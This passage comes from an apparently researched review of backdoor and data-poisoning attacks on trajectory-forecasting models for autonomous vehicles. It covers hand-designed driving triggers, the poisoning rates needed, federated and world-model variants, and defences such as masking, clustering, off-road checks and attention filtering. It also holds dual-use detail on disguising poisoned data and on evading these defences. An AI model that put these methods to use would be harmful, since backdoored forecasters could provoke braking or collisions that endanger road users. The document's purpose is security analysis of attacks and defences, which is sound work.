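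When the attacker had access to only half of the training data, the success rate fell from 91% to 86% on HiVT and from 79% to 72% on mmTransformer. At the 5% rate on LaneGCN, altering the scenes with the largest training gradients gave a tASR of 89%, compared with 71% for randomly chosen scenes. The attack also worked on Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, which take the map as an image, although the substitute model took it as lines.

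In the tests of larger attacks, the tASR values for one, two, three and four attacking vehicles are identical to those for poisoning rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% for all four Argoverse models. At least one set must be wrong, so it is unclear how much adding vehicles or raising the poisoning rate strengthens the attack.

### Triggers that a nearby car can drive

Messaoud's group designed their triggers by hand and placed them on a different car from the one whose forecast they wanted to change. This gets around a limit of ordinary attacks, which barely affected the forecasts for other cars in experiments by Cao's group. Messaoud's group attacked AutoBot, trained on nuScenes. When they compared triggers, the forecast they wanted to produce was braking, and later they also used a right turn.

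They compared four kinds of trigger:

- A spatial trigger is a car at a set place, 25 m ahead of or behind the target along the lane.
- A temporal trigger is a motion pattern at a random place near the target. One version is a car that brakes, and the other is a rare pattern of slowing, speeding up and slowing again.
- A behavioural trigger is a second car that copies another car's motion.
- A composite trigger combines position and motion, such as a car that brakes behind the target.

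The table shows the distance in metres between the triggered forecast and the attacker's path at two poisoning rates. An unpoisoned model had an ADE of 3.5 m on clean data.

| Trigger | 10% poisoned | 30% poisoned | Clean ADE at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 25 m ahead | 5.6 | about 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Car 25 m behind | 5.9 | about 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Braking, random place | 6.4 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Slow, fast, slow pattern | – | 2.9 | 3.8 |

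The spatial triggers worked poorly at the lower rate because ordinary traffic often produces them. Suppose the attacker adds the trigger to a share $p$ of all scenes, and it appears by chance in a share $c$ of the others. Among scenes that contain the trigger, the share with the attacker's future is

$$\frac{p}{p + c\,(1-p)}$$

If the trigger is a car about 25 m ahead and 10% of ordinary scenes also contain one, poisoning 10% of the training scenes means that only 53% of the scenes with the trigger are poisoned. Poisoning 30% raises this share to 81%. If the trigger appears by chance in one ordinary scene in 1,000, poisoning 5% of the training scenes gives a share of 98%. A common trigger also activates the backdoor without any attacker, which raises the clean error and may expose the backdoor.

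The model learned the behavioural trigger well at a poisoning rate of 10%, and its clean error stayed within 5 cm of normal, but the trigger requires two drivers to move in step. Messaoud's group therefore concentrated on the composite trigger. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the forecast was about as close to the attacker's path as clean forecasts are to the truth. Its distance from the car's true future rose from 3.5 m to 6.7 m with the braking response and to 4.6 m with the right turn. The clean error rose by less than 1 m, which Messaoud's group call slight, although 1 m would be more than a quarter of the original error.

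The trigger worked even though the braking car was behind the target, where it should hardly affect the target. AutoBot has no built-in rule about which neighbours matter, so it learned whatever link the data contained. But even when every training scene contained the backdoor, the forecast was on average more than 2 m from the attacker's path, so the attacker can choose the manoeuvre but not the exact path.

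This trigger takes little skill to drive. The attacker brakes from speed $v_0$ to a stop in two seconds, a deceleration of $v_0/2$ per second. At 8 m/s that is 4 m/s², firm but ordinary braking. At 15 m/s it is 7.5 m/s², an emergency stop that could cause a rear-end collision.

### Access and realism

Neither group assumes access to the victim's model. Messaoud's attacker only needs to be able to change tracks in part of the dataset. Pourkeshavarz's attacker must also read much of the dataset, train a substitute model on it and change its lane data.

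Messaoud's hand-written trigger is more realistic on the road than Pourkeshavarz's, which comes from a search over one scene. A driver performing Pourkeshavarz's trigger probably faces the same problems of timing and precision as with other adversarial histories. Pourkeshavarz's poisoned training data is more plausible, however, because the bent roads make the false futures look correct, while Messaoud's scenes show cars that brake or turn for no visible reason.

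A developer could check for altered maps and tracks by comparing them with other data. Recordings from one city normally share a map, so a street that bends by 11 m in one scene wouldn't match any other scene from the same place. A changed track wouldn't match the original camera and lidar recordings. A team that receives only tracks and cropped sections of the map can't make either comparison.

Neither group drove a trigger past a real vehicle or connected a backdoored forecaster to a planner, so it is unknown how often these false forecasts would cause braking or a collision.

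### How plausible the poisoning rates are

A 5% poisoning rate requires altering far fewer examples in a small public dataset than in data from a large fleet. The nuScenes training set has 32,186 examples, so 5% is about 1,600. Each 20-second recording yields dozens of examples, so an attacker could reach that number by altering every example in about 30 recordings. These examples overlap heavily, though, so the attack might be weaker than one spread over the whole dataset. The attacker would also have to change the copy that developers use. Comparing a download with the publisher's checksum, a short code computed from the file, would reveal a tampered mirror but not a change made before publication.

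Staging poisoned scenes on the road is hardly practical against a company that trains on its own recordings. If the company uses 10 million eight-second scenes, poisoning 5% of them without overlap would take about 1,100 hours of driving next to its vehicles, with a second car to perform the response. An employee or supplier who can edit the processed tracks is a more likely attacker. Staging would be easier against companies that deliberately collect rare manoeuvres, because their selection would favour scenes containing the trigger.

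Federated learning also lets attackers poison training, because each car trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the updated weights. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) simulated 40 cars, four of them malicious, and poisoned 30% of each malicious car's data, or 3% of all the data. Their model predicts the ego vehicle's path from a camera image, and the trigger was a red square, so the result bears only indirectly on models that forecast from motion histories.

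Without a defence, the trigger raised the average error score from 3.19 to 3.52. With each of six defences on the server, the increase was between 0.06 and 0.39. Garg's group conclude that none of the defences stopped the attack. They do not report how the red square affects a clean model, so some of this small increase may come from the square covering part of the image. The server never sees the cars' data, so nobody there can inspect the training scenes.

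Attacks are easiest when the victim downloads trained weights, because the attacker controls the whole training run and can use any poisoning rate. Dai et al. (2026), in *TrojanTO*, added backdoors to already trained control models using only 0.3% of trajectories. They did not test driving, but if a similar attack worked on a forecaster, the 5% to 30% rates in the earlier studies would seem a poor estimate of the minimum an attacker needs.

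### Newer attacks

Work from 2025 and 2026 extends the results to other models. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction Models With Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the 2023 study, adds the Wayformer model and the Argoverse 2 dataset. It reports that poisoning 5% of the training samples is still enough to implant a backdoor, so the weakness is not limited to AutoBot or nuScenes.

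Longer forecasts do not seem to protect a model either. *BACKTIME* (2024), the first backdoor attack on forecasts of several related time series, reached 12 steps ahead, according to *BadTime* (2025), whose own attack reaches 720 steps. A six-second forecast has 12 steps on nuScenes and 60 on Argoverse 2. *BACKTIME* also found that moments that a clean model predicts poorly are easier to poison. In traffic these are probably turns and stops, where Zhang's group measured higher errors without an attack.

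Attackers can now more easily keep a backdoor from activating by accident. Chen et al. (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks Against Offline RL Agents*, used the paths of other vehicles as triggers against five driving agents, which choose the ego vehicle's actions directly instead of forecasting other cars. During poisoning, they also added paths that resemble the trigger but are paired with normal behaviour. The agent learns to ignore these similar paths, so ordinary traffic is less likely to expose the backdoor.

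*BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a video world model, a network that predicts future camera images. A second network uses these predictions to plan the ego vehicle's path. The attacker adds a delivery rider in yellow to the past images of some training clips and leaves the recorded future unchanged, so the model learns to predict a clear road after seeing such a rider. The false label is genuine footage, so checking the future frames alone would find nothing wrong. Any similar rider might set off the backdoor, even without an attacker present.

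### Defences and what researchers tested

Messaoud's group measured the share of future trajectories that leave the road. With the right-turn response, this share rose from 5% in clean data to 9% at a poisoning rate of 10%, and to about 17% at 30%. Both increases imply that roughly 45% of the false turns left the road. An attacker could pass this check by poisoning only scenes in which the turn stays on the road. The braking response never raised the share above 5%, and the bent roads of Pourkeshavarz and colleagues pass the check by design.

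Hiding parts of the input during training worked better than the group's summary suggests. At a 10% poisoning rate, hiding each road user other than the target with a probability of 75% kept the triggered forecast 7.5 m from the attacker's path, only 1 m closer than an unpoisoned model's forecast. The clean ADE rose by about 10 cm. At a 30% poisoning rate, the same masking moved the forecast only 80 cm further from the attacker's path, so the backdoor largely survived.

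The group also clustered all futures to reduce the number of scenes a person must inspect. They calculated that if 5% of scenes are poisoned, inspecting fewer than 200 would give a 99% chance of seeing at least one poisoned scene. Random inspection needs only 90, because the chance of missing every poisoned scene in $n$ random draws is $0.95^n$, which falls below 1% at $n = 90$. The 2024 version reports that none of clustering, off-road checks and masking beat manual inspection of random samples, although its conclusion still recommends the first two. At the 0.3% poisoning rate of *TrojanTO*, random inspection would take about 1,500 scenes. It also works only if a person can recognise a poisoned scene, which is doubtful when the scene is disguised.

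Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tested gradient shaping, which clips unusually large gradients during training and adds noise to them. It lowered tASR only from 91% to 89% on HiVT and from 79% to 74% on mmTransformer. In the supplement to the conference version, *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2024), they smoothed the training tracks. This did not remove the backdoor, as HiVT's tASR stayed at 88%. But a developer would have noticed that its clean ADE rose from 0.75 m to 2.18 m, compared with 0.78 m for a clean model trained on smoothed tracks.

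Backdoors in image models often cause clean and poisoned inputs to form separate clusters in the model's internal representations. In a two-dimensional plot of AgentFormer's representations, clean and poisoned scenes overlapped. This is weak evidence that checking for such clusters fails, since the plot can hide a separation that exists in the full representations.

*Manipulating Trajectory Prediction Models with Backdoors*, the journal version of Messaoud's study, describes a defence that runs while the vehicle is driving. It filters out neighbours that receive unusually high attention from the network. Messaoud's group report lower attack success and no loss of clean accuracy. The filter could still be dangerous in rare scenes, because it might remove a car braking sharply just ahead, which also deserves unusually high attention. An attacker who knows about the filter could try to train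 a backdoor that spreads its effect over several neighbours.

Fine-tuning on clean data would be the natural defence for a team that starts from downloaded weights, but it seems no one has published a test of this on forecasters. The closest evidence comes from *Manipulating Neural Path Planners via Slight Perturbations* (2024), which studies networks that plan paths through a map. Fine-tuning had limited success there, probably because clean data rarely contain the trigger and so don't correct the false link between the trigger and the planted behaviour. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that sets off the backdoor, did recover a clear pattern from the poisoned planners. For a forecaster, the search would have to cover the motion of every neighbour, and it could easily return an ordinary adversarial history instead of the planted trigger.
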